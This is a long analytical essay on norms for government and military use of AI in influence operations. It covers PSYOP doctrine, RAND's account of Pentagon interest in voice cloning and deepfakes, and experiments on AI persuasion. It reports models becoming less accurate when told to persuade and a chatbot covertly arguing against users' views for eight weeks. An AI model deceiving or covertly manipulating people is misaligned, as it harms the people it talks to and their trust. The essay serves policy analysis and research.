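# Norms for government and military use of AI to influence what people believe

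## State influence operations and what AI adds to them

An influence operation is an organised effort by a state or other actor to change what a chosen audience believes or does. Armed forces and foreign ministries have run such operations for generations, using leaflets, loudspeakers, radio, television and, more recently, social media. *Military Information Support Operations*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2014 manual for this work, reports that between 14 and 21 October 2001 American bombers dropped more than ten million leaflets over Afghanistan, while an aircraft equipped as a studio transmitted two five-hour radio programmes a day.

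The same profession runs influence operations for very different purposes. A US team in Peru advertised the dates of aid deliveries to poor communities and wrote some of its messages in Quechua, an Andean language. In 2020, the US military also began a clandestine campaign that used fake social media accounts to discredit Chinese-made COVID-19 vaccines in the Philippines, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues directive to bring back ‘psyop’ terminology*. Few people would object to the aid messages, but many would object to the vaccine campaign.

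Generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images, audio or video, can now do much of the daily work of state influence operations. Unlike a leaflet, it can also reply to the people it targets. The limits that should apply to a government using it depend partly on the kind of activity and partly on the stages of the work at which a limit could take effect.

### PSYOP and its neighbours

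The American military term is psychological operations, or PSYOP. Pete Hegseth, secretary of the Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense), set out the current definition on 2 December 2025 in the memorandum *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025). It defines PSYOP as planned operations that "convey selected information and indicators to foreign audiences" to influence their emotions, motives and reasoning, and ultimately the behaviour of foreign governments, organisations, groups and individuals, in ways that favour the department's objectives.

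The only limit in that definition is that the audience must be foreign. It does not require the information to be true or the audience to know who sent it, and it allows operations to influence behaviour through reasoning or by other means. Any limits on falsehood, hidden sources or the means of influence therefore have to come from elsewhere.

In 2010 the department replaced "PSYOP" with "military information support operations", or MISO, partly to escape what Hegseth's memorandum calls "misleading or negative connotations". Myers (2017), in *The Army's psychological operations community is getting its name back*, reported that the Army's own specialists had gone back to calling themselves PSYOP, on the understanding that MISO described what they did and not who they were. Hegseth restored the old term for the whole department, saying it was clearer and would help to "revive the warrior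 ethos", and gave his officials until the end of the 2026 fiscal year to rewrite the governing instruction. The definition matches the one in the 2014 manual almost word for word. Hegseth also specified that "PSYOP" means the same as "MISO" in older statutes, so a law that restricts one also restricts the other.

Governments also address, mislead and pressure foreigners in other ways, and people often treat all these activities as the same thing. The Congressional Research Service (2024) noted that everyday speech treats "disinformation campaign" and "psychological operations" as synonyms, although disinformation is only one of the available tools. For example, a psychological operations poster that offers a reward for information about a bombing may be true. The activities differ mainly in who the audience is, whether the sponsor (whoever pays for or directs the message) gives its name,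 and who authorises the work.

| Activity | Audience | Does the sponsor give its name? | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSYOP | Foreign groups, whether hostile, neutral or friendly | At once, later or never, as the approved programme specifies | The defence secretary or the under secretary for policy |
| Public affairs | Domestic and foreign publics, and the forces themselves | Yes | Military commands, through their public affairs staff |
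| Public diplomacy | Foreign publics | Normally yes | The State Department and its ambassadors |
| Military deception | Enemy decision-makers | No | Military commanders |
| Covert action | People and institutions abroad | No, by definition | The president |

The doctrine separates PSYOP more firmly from public affairs than from public diplomacy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe public affairs as distributing factual information to audiences at home and abroad, and they keep it apart from PSYOP while asking that the two not contradict each other. PSYOP soldiers work in US embassies under the heading of "defense support to public diplomacy", and in peacetime an ambassador may restrict PSYOP in the host country. The same soldiers can also deliver safety messages inside the United States, for example after a hurricane, but a civilian agency then supplies the themes and approves the products,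 and the doctrine does not count the work as PSYOP.

Military deception aims only to make an enemy misjudge US forces, their intentions or their movements. For example, *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones* (Peck, 2026) describes a call for proposals for AI "personas" that would make decoy phones emit signals like those of real people going about their day. They are meant to fool an enemy's pattern-finding software. Rules about honest persuasion hardly apply to such a case, and it would be a mistake to write them so broadly that they forbade it. However, PSYOP units do support deception, and the Joint Chiefs tell commanders to weigh the gain against a possible loss of credibility with the press and local people.

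PSYOP can be hard to distinguish from covert action. US law defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government intends to hide its role, and each such activity requires a formal presidential authorisation called a finding. A PSYOP programme may also leave the United States unnamed. The manual lists attribution as "immediate, delayed, or non-attributed", but in the same pages it states that the military's standing instruction on PSYOP "does not authorize covert MISO". The statute's exemption for "traditional military activities" reconciles the two. An unattributed PSYOP campaign must either fit within that exemption or receive a presidential finding, so the breadth of the exemption determines how much anonymous messaging the Pentagon can do on its own authority.

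### Where in the work a rule could apply

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on military information support operations, formerly called PSYOP, divides an effort into seven phases: planning, target audience analysis, series development, product design, approval, dissemination and assessment. The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, hosts the manual as *JP 3-13.2, Military Information Support Operations, dated 21 November 2014*. This edition is probably out of date, since the Joint Chiefs' *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart of March 2025, omits it and lists another publication on the subject, JP 3-53, which only holders of a military access card can open. The sequence has likely survived the latest revision, though, because it is common sense and an earlier edition, which still used the PSYOP name, had the first five phases in the same order.

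Planning produces a "programme", a document that sets the objectives, target audiences, themes to stress and to avoid, attribution, means of delivery, funding and the people who may approve products. A regional commander sends it up through the Joint Staff to the defence secretary's office, where other departments comment on it. Starting an approved programme takes a separate order, and only the official who approved the objectives and audiences may change them. Limits on audience and sponsorship should be set at the programme stage, because a senior person has to write both down then.

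Next, analysts assess how open each approved foreign group is to influence and how able it is to bring about what the commander wants. The military's background studies of a country also "identify vulnerabilities" in its people. A ban on manipulation (influence that bypasses a person's judgment or exploits weaknesses in it instead of giving reasons) would have to cover this stage, because the choice of which weakness to exploit is made before anyone drafts a message.

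The staff then build a "series", which is all the messages and actions for one audience and one objective. If the objective is for residents to report crime to a hotline, the series might include wanted posters, cards with the phone number, radio spots and visits to community leaders. Reviewers check, among other things, the "accuracy of persuasive arguments or techniques", which might mean that the arguments are true or only that they suit the audience. Designers make the individual products and test them on people before use. A rule against falsehood or deepfakes (realistic AI-made or AI-altered recordings of events that did not happen as shown) would apply to the products themselves.

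Approval starts with the commander of the unit that made the series and goes up through staff officers to whatever level the secretary has chosen. Full production may not start until approval is complete. The Joint Chiefs also want the chain to be short and call for an "uncomplicated, rapid" process. A requirement for human review would be part of this approval process and would compete with the Joint Chiefs' wish to keep it short.

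After dissemination comes assessment, and the manual's own success stories show how hard that is. In one of them, Afghan police reported that six Taliban fighters had surrendered, with 25 more expected, after hearing broadcasts that told them to stop fighting. The broadcasts may well have done it. But there was no comparable group of fighters who had not heard them, and the Joint Chiefs concede that events beyond anyone's control shape behaviour as well. This bears on the form a limit should take. A rule that gives way whenever the expected benefit is large enough is only as good as somebody's estimate of the benefit, and in the field those estimates are poor. (Controlled experiments on AI-written persuasion do better.)

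### What AI changes at each stage

RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities*, a research brief from July 2025, is a useful source on what the Pentagon wants from AI in this work. RAND does a great deal of work for the US government. For the full study behind the brief, researchers interviewed 18 experts and ran a workshop for 24 people from the military's influence organisations, according to the Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI*. That is a good way to learn what practitioners would like to have, but it can't show whether the tools would change anyone's mind.

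The researchers' main judgment is that AI mostly "force-multiplies a host of existing capabilities". Staff could already study audiences, write messages, rebut an adversary and run a social media campaign. With AI, they could do these things faster, on a larger scale and perhaps better. This seems right for most of the stages.

For audience analysis, the full study, which The Sociable's *Pentagon looks to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025) quotes at length, describes software that would merge social media posts, television news, blogs and academic articles with secret intelligence into one picture, updated almost as events occur. One participant suggested a chatbot that would stand in for the target audience, so that staff could test messages on it before trying them on people. Pretesting would then take minutes. But the chatbot might not react as real people would, and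 any such error would pass directly into the series.

The 2014 manual has PSYOP units hire linguists, local writers and on-air personalities wherever they go. The RAND study expects AI to bring quick translation of documents, near-real-time translation of speech, and smaller teams that produce more content. This would save money and time, but units may lose local writers who can tell an officer that a message is insulting or untrue. A translation model would probably translate the message without objecting.

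At the design stage, the models supply pictures, video and voices, and "force multiplier" begins to seem too mild a term. RAND's brief mentions videos that purport to show well-known public figures making statements for or against a political view. The full study reports a wish among tactical units to clone voices, so that a team could "mimic an enemy commander" and get his troops to surrender. Impersonation is old in war, but it used to require a gifted mimic. A cloned voice also runs into two limits, because the recording is fake and the listener is wrong about who is speaking. But the purpose in this example is to save soldiers' lives, and anyone proposing a flat ban on deepfakes would have to explain why that does not matter or make an exception for it.

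AI's ability to hold a conversation is the larger change from past practice. When US aircraft broadcast messages over insurgent radio networks in Afghanistan, the fighters sometimes tried to talk back, or called on the same frequency once the broadcast had ended, but the messages were prerecorded and could not reply. A conversational model could talk with thousands of people in their own languages, fitting each answer to what the person had just said. The seven phases are built around a finished product that one person approves and another then delivers. In a live exchange, an officer can approve the model, its instructions and the subjects it must avoid, but not the replies themselves, because the model writes them after the approval stage.

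AI strains the approval process even for ordinary posters and posts. Suppose a unit that used to make five products a week now makes five hundred. Its commander can find many more reviewers, accept a long queue, or let each reviewer look less closely, and only the last option requires no extra staff or time. RAND's researchers worried about scale and warned that AI could "increase the damage caused by a poor decision". The harms they named include reaching the wrong audience, hurting civilians and undermining American credibility. They also listed the models' tendency to invent things, and noted how hard it has become to keep messages for foreigners away from Americans. This last problem is called spillover, which happens when a message reaches people it was not aimed at.

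For delivery, small units need tools that work offline on a stand-alone laptop, according to the study. In practice, a model that runs this way is likely to be open-weight, meaning that users can download its trained parameters and run it without the developer's supervision. Usage rules that an AI company enforces by monitoring its own servers could not be enforced on such a model. For assessment, the researchers hope that AI will help planners choose sensible measures and track effects, which often appear well after the message. Planners would still have difficulty knowing what would have happened without the message.

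### What is in use and what is planned

Much of the above was still aspirational when RAND's researchers compiled it. They found no department-wide plan for AI in influence work, little investment, and units buying tools piecemeal. They urged the responsible Pentagon offices to write guidelines for AI-generated output. They treated one tool as already built, the Army's Ghost Machine, which lets operators use cheap, accessible technology to mimic, target and influence enemy soldiers.

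Training has also changed. Wasickanin (2026), in *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare*, reported that 44 students graduated in April 2026 from a rebuilt PSYOP course in which AI helps "generate relevant solutions at speed". Major Wasickanin is an Army public affairs officer giving his own views, and he writes as an enthusiast. The old course focused on messages to whole populations and on countering radicalisation, while the new one teaches students to disrupt an enemy commander's decisions in a large war. Using AI to influence a commander raises fewer moral problems than using it on a city's population, so the change of target, if real, removes some of the worry.

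Other items remain requests, which are not evidence of working systems. The decoy phones were still at the call-for-proposals stage in September 2026. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) disclosed that US Special Operations Command has expressed interest in machine learning that could "suppress dissenting arguments" abroad.

The record of actual use is longer for rival states. RAND's brief describes a Russian campaign, DoppelGänger, that used generative AI to spread pro-Russian stories through copies of real news sites. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), a study from Hybrid CoE, a European centre on hybrid threats, examined how China and Russia have used AI in their information manipulation abroad and called for urgent countermeasures. The comparison is lopsided because Western researchers look hardest for foreign campaigns and the Pentagon does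 not publish its own.

### The proposed limits

Seven limits are on the table. Any of them could serve as a red line, a rule that forbids a kind of conduct whatever its expected benefit in a particular case, or as a weaker presumption that a senior official may set aside for good reason. As one-sentence rules they run:

- A government should not use AI to influence people by exploiting weaknesses in their judgment, including weaknesses that a model has inferred about one particular person.
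- A government should not aim influence operations at its own citizens, and should keep operations aimed at others from reaching them.
- A government should not run influence operations on the public of an allied state without that state's consent.
- A government should not hide its sponsorship of a message or assign the message falsely to somebody else.
- A government should not spread falsehoods, pass off deepfakes as genuine, or arrange true facts so that they mislead.
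- A government should not let an AI system send messages to an audience unless a responsible person has approved them.
- A government should not secretly shape what general-purpose chatbots tell the people who use them.

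## How much AI-written persuasion changes beliefs

Field reports such as the one about the Taliban surrenders lack a comparison group, which an experiment provides. Researchers randomly choose who gets a persuasive message, then ask everybody the same questions. The difference between the two groups' answers is the persuasion effect, usually given in percentage points.

In experiments on AI persuasion, ten minutes of text chat with a model often shifts political opinions by around 10 points, which is more than skilled human persuaders do. When researchers had a model argue its case during people's ordinary use of a chatbot, the shift was closer to 1 point. Both results are probably right, and the reasons they differ matter for deciding which limits are worth having.

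### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement ended 10 points higher than in the control group, not that one person in ten changed their mind.

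The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers then varied the things that a sponsor with money might try to improve.

| What they changed | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| The developer's further training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Training aimed at persuasion | Open-weight Llama models with and without it | 2.3 |
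| Prompting | "Use facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | With and without information about the person | 0.4 |

A model's size affects its persuasiveness less than one might expect. Two versions of GPT-4o of roughly equal size differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers would predict from making a model a hundred times larger.

In the training aimed at persuasion, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change opinion most. The second model had been trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations. This method raised a small Llama model's effect on opinion from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. The offline tools that PSYOP units want therefore need not be weak persuaders. The models tested are now old, which strengthens the evidence that small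 models can be persuasive.

A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. In the same comparison for GPT-4.5, the chat was 52% more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

### More persuasion, less accuracy

Telling the model to use facts made it more persuasive than any psychological technique the researchers tried. Moral appeals and deep canvassing, a campaign method based on sympathetic questioning, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The number of claims seems to explain the advantage of using facts, since each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

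Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of these claims, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. Errors tended to be more common where the AI was more persuasive. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also 12.5 points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version. The selection method that made Llama models more persuasive lowered their accuracy by about 2 points. The researchers estimated that a system combining everything that increased persuasion would have an effect of 15.9 points, with 22 claims per conversation. Nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

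The evidence suggests that the falsehoods did not do the persuading. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims added no persuasive effect once the total number of claims was taken into account. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A likelier explanation for the falsehoods is that a model pressed for twenty facts on a narrow question runs out of good ones and makes up the rest.

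### Models against human persuaders

Governments already employ people to persuade, so it is useful to compare AI with human persuaders. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Their main experiment involved 1,242 people, some of whom were paid to do well on a quiz of ten two-choice questions while a partner argued for the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a person.

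People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Claude changed the score by a similar amount whether it argued for right answers, which raised it to 82%, or wrong ones, which lowered it to 55%. Human persuaders moved the score by about 8 points in either direction.

However, Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point with each question. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's argument for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60% of the time instead of 73%. There was no similar drop with human partners. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was no more persuasive overall than the human persuaders in the first experiment, although it was better at misleading people. The humans were also fairly weak competition, regardless of financial incentives, since they typed about 14 words per question to Claude's 70.

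*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with four groups of people. The AI models shifted opinions by about 14 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people, 6.9 for professional canvassers, 7.2 for winners of an online persuasion tournament, and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for eight hours. After two sessions of coaching based on the AI's methods, they still shifted opinions by 4 points less than the AI did.

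The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers held it to human length and speed. Normally, the AI wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while a debater wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. Such a model would therefore give a PSYOP unit something about as good as its best writer that never has to pause.

Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled them and traced much of the variation to differences in context between studies. The AI outperformed experts in long text chats, and it would be rash to extend that result to posters, radio or a visit from a village elder.

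In the contest with the debaters, people could hardly tell when their partner's facts were wrong, which matters for any rule about truth. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's feeling that their partner had "lied or made things up".

### Votes, actions and personal messages

Opinions about candidates should be harder to shift than opinions about policies that people rarely consider. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, stated votes for a candidate were 2 to 3 points higher among people who had talked to the model supporting that candidate than among people who had talked to the one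 supporting the rival. In Canada and Poland, the gap was 6 to 10 points. These gaps overstate the effect of a single model because they compare people persuaded in opposite directions. The American shifts from before the chat to after it were only 1.4 and 2.1 points.

Facts mattered here too. When the Canadian bot was told to avoid them, its gain for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre dropped from 7.2 points to 2.5. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a published summary of the election experiments. The American result is probably the best guide to persuasion on subjects where people have firm views, such as a war in their own country.

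Psychological operations (PSYOP) ultimately aim to change behaviour, and opinion is a poor guide to behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their names and email addresses. A chat with an AI lasting about seven minutes raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the methods that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures.

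Opinions changed mostly among people who had disagreed, while signatures came mostly from people who already agreed. A government that wants sympathisers abroad to act may therefore find AI more useful than one that wants to convert opponents. But signing a petition takes much less effort and risk than surrendering or joining a protest. In the contest with the canvassers, an AI also raised far more money for a children's charity, but after four and a half months neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

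Personalised messages have caused more alarm than the results justify. In the three big British experiments, models received a person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine further details such as age, gender and party. No method of personalising the messages added as much as 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) notes that personal targeting assumes different people respond differently to the same message. If a good fact persuades nearly everyone a little, tailoring cannot add much. One exception comes from Poland, where removing personalisation made no clear difference to which candidate people chose but did weaken one bot's ability to make its candidate's supporters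 more likely to vote.

Models can shift opinions even when they are not instructed to persuade. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy with six models that had no such instruction, and 44% of those who discussed American politics said their views had changed. The shifts were smaller than in experiments with persuasive models, and they tended to go in the same direction as those in deliberative polls, where citizens study balanced material and question experts. Part of the effect of a persuasive chat therefore probably comes from informed discussion of any kind. Experiments can't isolate that part if their control group has no conversation or chats about an unrelated topic such as travel.

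### Outside the laboratory

Researchers first tested AI propaganda in written articles. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Iran or Russia and had GPT-3 write new ones on the same topics. They tested both sets on 8,221 Americans in December 2021. Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propagandist's main point, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original article and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's. Agreement reached 52.7% when the researchers used a better prompt and had a person choose the best of three outputs. So GPT-3, which is now outdated, could persuade about as well as working propagandists, provided that people read its articles.

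It is harder to establish whether real propagandists gained from this. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word. Stray notes from the model in the published text showed that they then began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles with a chosen slant. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier high level, and the site covered a wider range of topics.

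The researchers then showed 880 Americans articles on the war in Ukraine from before and after the change, which had more than doubled the site's output. Both sets of articles raised agreement with the article's main point, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible.

This is good evidence about article production but almost none about influence on readers. The respondents were a paid panel reading what the researchers gave them, and nobody measured how the articles affected the site's real visitors. Other things may also have changed at the site that September. The site's great success, a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, was one of a few carefully invented stories. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of Congress. The AI-written articles probably served mainly to make the site look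 like a newspaper.

The number of people a campaign reaches is an equally poor measure of how much it changes beliefs. Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people during the 2016 US election and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Researchers still disagree about whether it changed anything.

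The best evidence on ordinary chatbot use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot with the features of commercial chatbots, let people get used to it for four weeks, and randomly divided 3,160 American voters into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some had a single, openly persuasive conversation like those used in most persuasion experiments.

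Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions are spread), while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the quiet persuasion moved opinion by about 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

Lack of attention explains part of the gap. Forty percent of the group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers picked a subject related to work and money, paid people to chat at least ten times a week, and added prompts about the economy when too few openings arose. Most people do not use chatbots for politics. During one week in September 2026, about half a percent of American conversations with Claude were about elections and voting. Passing mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation,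 compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more arguments but were no more persuaded.

Persuasion also depends on trust in the source. Although the chatbot had instructions to be discreet, people in the persuasion group rated it slightly more biased than others did and were less inclined to keep using it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT argued for economists' consensus against common misconceptions, it persuaded people less if they believed it was politically biased. An American military message to a hostile population would start with far less trust than a chatbot that people have chosen to use.

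Most experiments also leave out competing messages. Survey participants hear only the model's argument, while a real audience also hears from its own government, its relatives and the other side's propagandists. In the election experiments, bots for rival candidates pushed voters in opposite directions. If both had reached the same voter, much of their effect would presumably have cancelled out.

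The effects also fade. The contest between AI and debaters has the longest follow-up, at five to ten months. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

These findings may also not generalize to PSYOP audiences. The participants were mostly British and American adults who had volunteered to take surveys. Many PSYOP audiences are living through a war and speak languages in which the models may be weaker. No experiment described here tested such an audience.

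### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how these factors combine. Suppose a government wants people in another country to support a peacekeeping mission and sends them messages that invite them to chat with an AI model. The number who still hold the new view a month later is

people reached × share who engage × effect × share of the effect that lasts.

Suppose a campaign's messages reach 1,000,000 people and 1% of them, or 10,000, have a proper conversation. If those conversations raise support for the mission by 10 percentage points, 1,000 more people will support it. If 40% of that effect lasts, the campaign will have gained 400 supporters, or one for every 2,500 people reached.

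The table varies one factor at a time and holds the others fixed. The range for the effect runs from the before-and-after shift in the American election to the effect of the single open conversation about basic income. The range for how much of it lasts runs from the ten-month follow-up to Velez and colleagues' three-week follow-up on opinions of social media. The ranges for reach and engagement are guesses.

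| Factor | Low | Starting value | High | Lasting supporters, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 4 to 40,000 |
| Share who engage | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 40 to 4,000 |
| Effect | 2 points | 10 points | 21 points | 80 to 840 |
| Share that lasts | 14% | 40% | 60% | 140 to 600 |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, so a factor's importance depends on how far it can realistically vary. On these figures, reach matters most, followed by engagement. The two are linked, because a message sent to everybody interests a smaller share of the people who receive it. The outcome depends mainly on their product, which is the number of people who pay attention. The model's persuasiveness, which has received most of the research and headlines, can change the result by a factor of about ten.

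A chat is about one and a half times as persuasive as a short written message, so if the effects last equally well, a message that twice as many people read will have a larger total effect. How much labour AI saves depends on how many people engage. Ten thousand nine-minute chats take 1,500 hours, which a team of ten could do in about a month. If engagement were 10%, the chats would take 15,000 hours, and only AI would be practical.

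If anything, the formula overestimates the effect. In the basic income experiment, being in the persuasion group raised the chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Multiplying that by the effect of the open conversation, 0.36 standard deviations, predicts a shift of 0.18 standard deviations. The actual shift was less than a fifth of that. A field campaign planned around a laboratory effect is likely to fall short by a similar margin.

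### What the numbers imply for limits

Small average effects weaken some arguments for limits. It is hard to argue that a campaign controls what a country believes if it gains only 400 lasting supporters out of a million people. But with effects that small, an official who wants to run the campaign cannot claim that national security depends on it. These results are also a reason to doubt most requests for an exception based on expected benefit.

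Some harms also do not depend on whether the message persuades anyone. If a government lies about being the sponsor, it deceives everyone the message reaches, and it would lose credibility with all of them if they found out. Averages can also hide important cases. Velez and colleagues point out that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election, and the petition experiments suggest that AI is good at getting people who already agree to act.

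The evidence most weakens the case for limits justified only by the supposed power of the technology. It gives little support to a ban on drafting messages with AI, for example, because GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the human propagandists'. It gives more support to controls on volume, because AI can multiply the number of conversations, and that number affects the result most.

The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy strengthens the case for a truth rule, and it also suggests that obeying the rule would reduce persuasion only slightly. In the most persuasive system that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated, between six and seven of the 22 claims per conversation were inaccurate. At 0.3 points per claim, deleting them all would lower the persuasive effect by about 2 points out of 15.9. This estimate is rough because it treats a correlation as a cause, and replacing the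 false claims with true ones might avoid the loss entirely. In a long campaign, honesty may even be more persuasive, since people in the quiz experiment discounted Claude's advice after seeing through a false argument.

The same evidence shows that a rule against deliberate lying would miss most of the problem. Except in the one condition that tested deception, nobody told the persuasive models to deceive. They became less accurate because they were asked to persuade. Telling them to be truthful is not enough either. Commenting on the election experiments, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn of "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful" (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025). In *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), they add that the errors were more common when the bots argued for right-wing positions. Since audiences cannot spot the errors, the sponsor must be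 responsible for checking messages before they go out or, for live conversation, testing the system beforehand.

Personalisation added less than half a point to the average persuasive effect in the experiments. This suggests that a ban on personal targeting would barely reduce a sponsor's influence, but it is weak evidence about what a model could do if it targeted people's weaknesses. The researchers gave their models people's opinions, ages and party loyalties, not a list of each person's fears, debts or griefs with instructions to use it.

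## Persuasion, manipulation and messages fitted to individuals

A ban on manipulation is of little use unless the officer reviewing a message can tell whether it is manipulative. People use the word for everything from flattery to brainwashing, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition. A rough definition is enough for a government rule, as long as it distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, deception and coercion.

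### One surrender message, four ways

In September 2022, Ukraine launched a psychological operation that uses phones and social media to urge Russian soldiers to surrender, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *I Want to Live*. The messages in this table are invented but have the same aim.

| Kind of influence | How it works | A surrender message of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives true, relevant reasons and leaves the soldier to weigh them | "We hold both roads out. Prisoners get food and a doctor. Call this number." |
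| Manipulation | Bypasses his judgment or exploits a weakness in it | To a man who has not slept for three nights and whose brother has just died: "Your mother cannot bury another son." |
| Deception | Makes him believe something false | "Your commander fled last night," when the commander is still at his post |
| Coercion | Uses a threat to close off the alternatives | "Surrender, or we will shell the street where your parents live." |

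The definitions are close to those that Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) adopted for experiments at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Their paper treats deception as a special case of manipulation. Keeping the two separate is more convenient because a reviewer can check a false statement against the facts, but every word of a manipulative message may be true. Skerker (2023), who teaches at the US Naval Academy, also separates them in *The Ethics of Military Influence Operations* and places manipulation between persuasion and coercion. Coerced people know that someone is forcing them, while manipulated people think they are making up their minds in the usual way.

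Surrender appeals are an awkward case because they all carry the threat that the army sending them will otherwise keep shooting. That threat is lawful, and a soldier who surrenders because he doesn't want to die has a good reason. But the law of war forbids some other threats. *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression during armed conflicts* (Khan, 2022), a report to the UN General Assembly, lists among these threats to leave no survivors and threats of violence meant to terrorise civilians. The message about the parents' street would almost certainly break that law.

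### What makes influence manipulative

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, updated March 2026) explains why manipulation can't be defined as influence that bypasses reason. This is many people's first idea of manipulation, and subliminal advertising supposedly works this way. If "bypass" means that the victim does no thinking, hardly anything qualifies. People often think about a guilt trip for days, and the soldier would think hard about his mother. If it means any influence other than argument, the definition is too broad, because it includes dressing up for a job interview and showing people graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking.

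Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation instead as hidden influence, which people don't notice and could not easily come to notice. Nagging and peer pressure are counterexamples, since the victim can see what is going on. But the definition is right that concealment matters, at least for messages built from personal data. If the soldier knew that an analyst had read his letters home and picked out the funeral, the message would probably lose much of its force.

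On another account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes as the most influential, manipulation is a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator considers faulty, such as guilt over something that was not the person's fault. This account explains many cases, including Iago's treatment of Othello, but it does not easily explain emotional blackmail, where the threat to withdraw a friendship may be sincere.

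Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covers more of these cases. Under it, people manipulate when they deceive someone or play on a supposed weakness. Philosophers object that this joins two different things with an "or" without saying what they have in common. This is a fair objection to a theory, but it matters much less for a rule. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that law can manage with an approximate definition that picks out the cases worth regulating.

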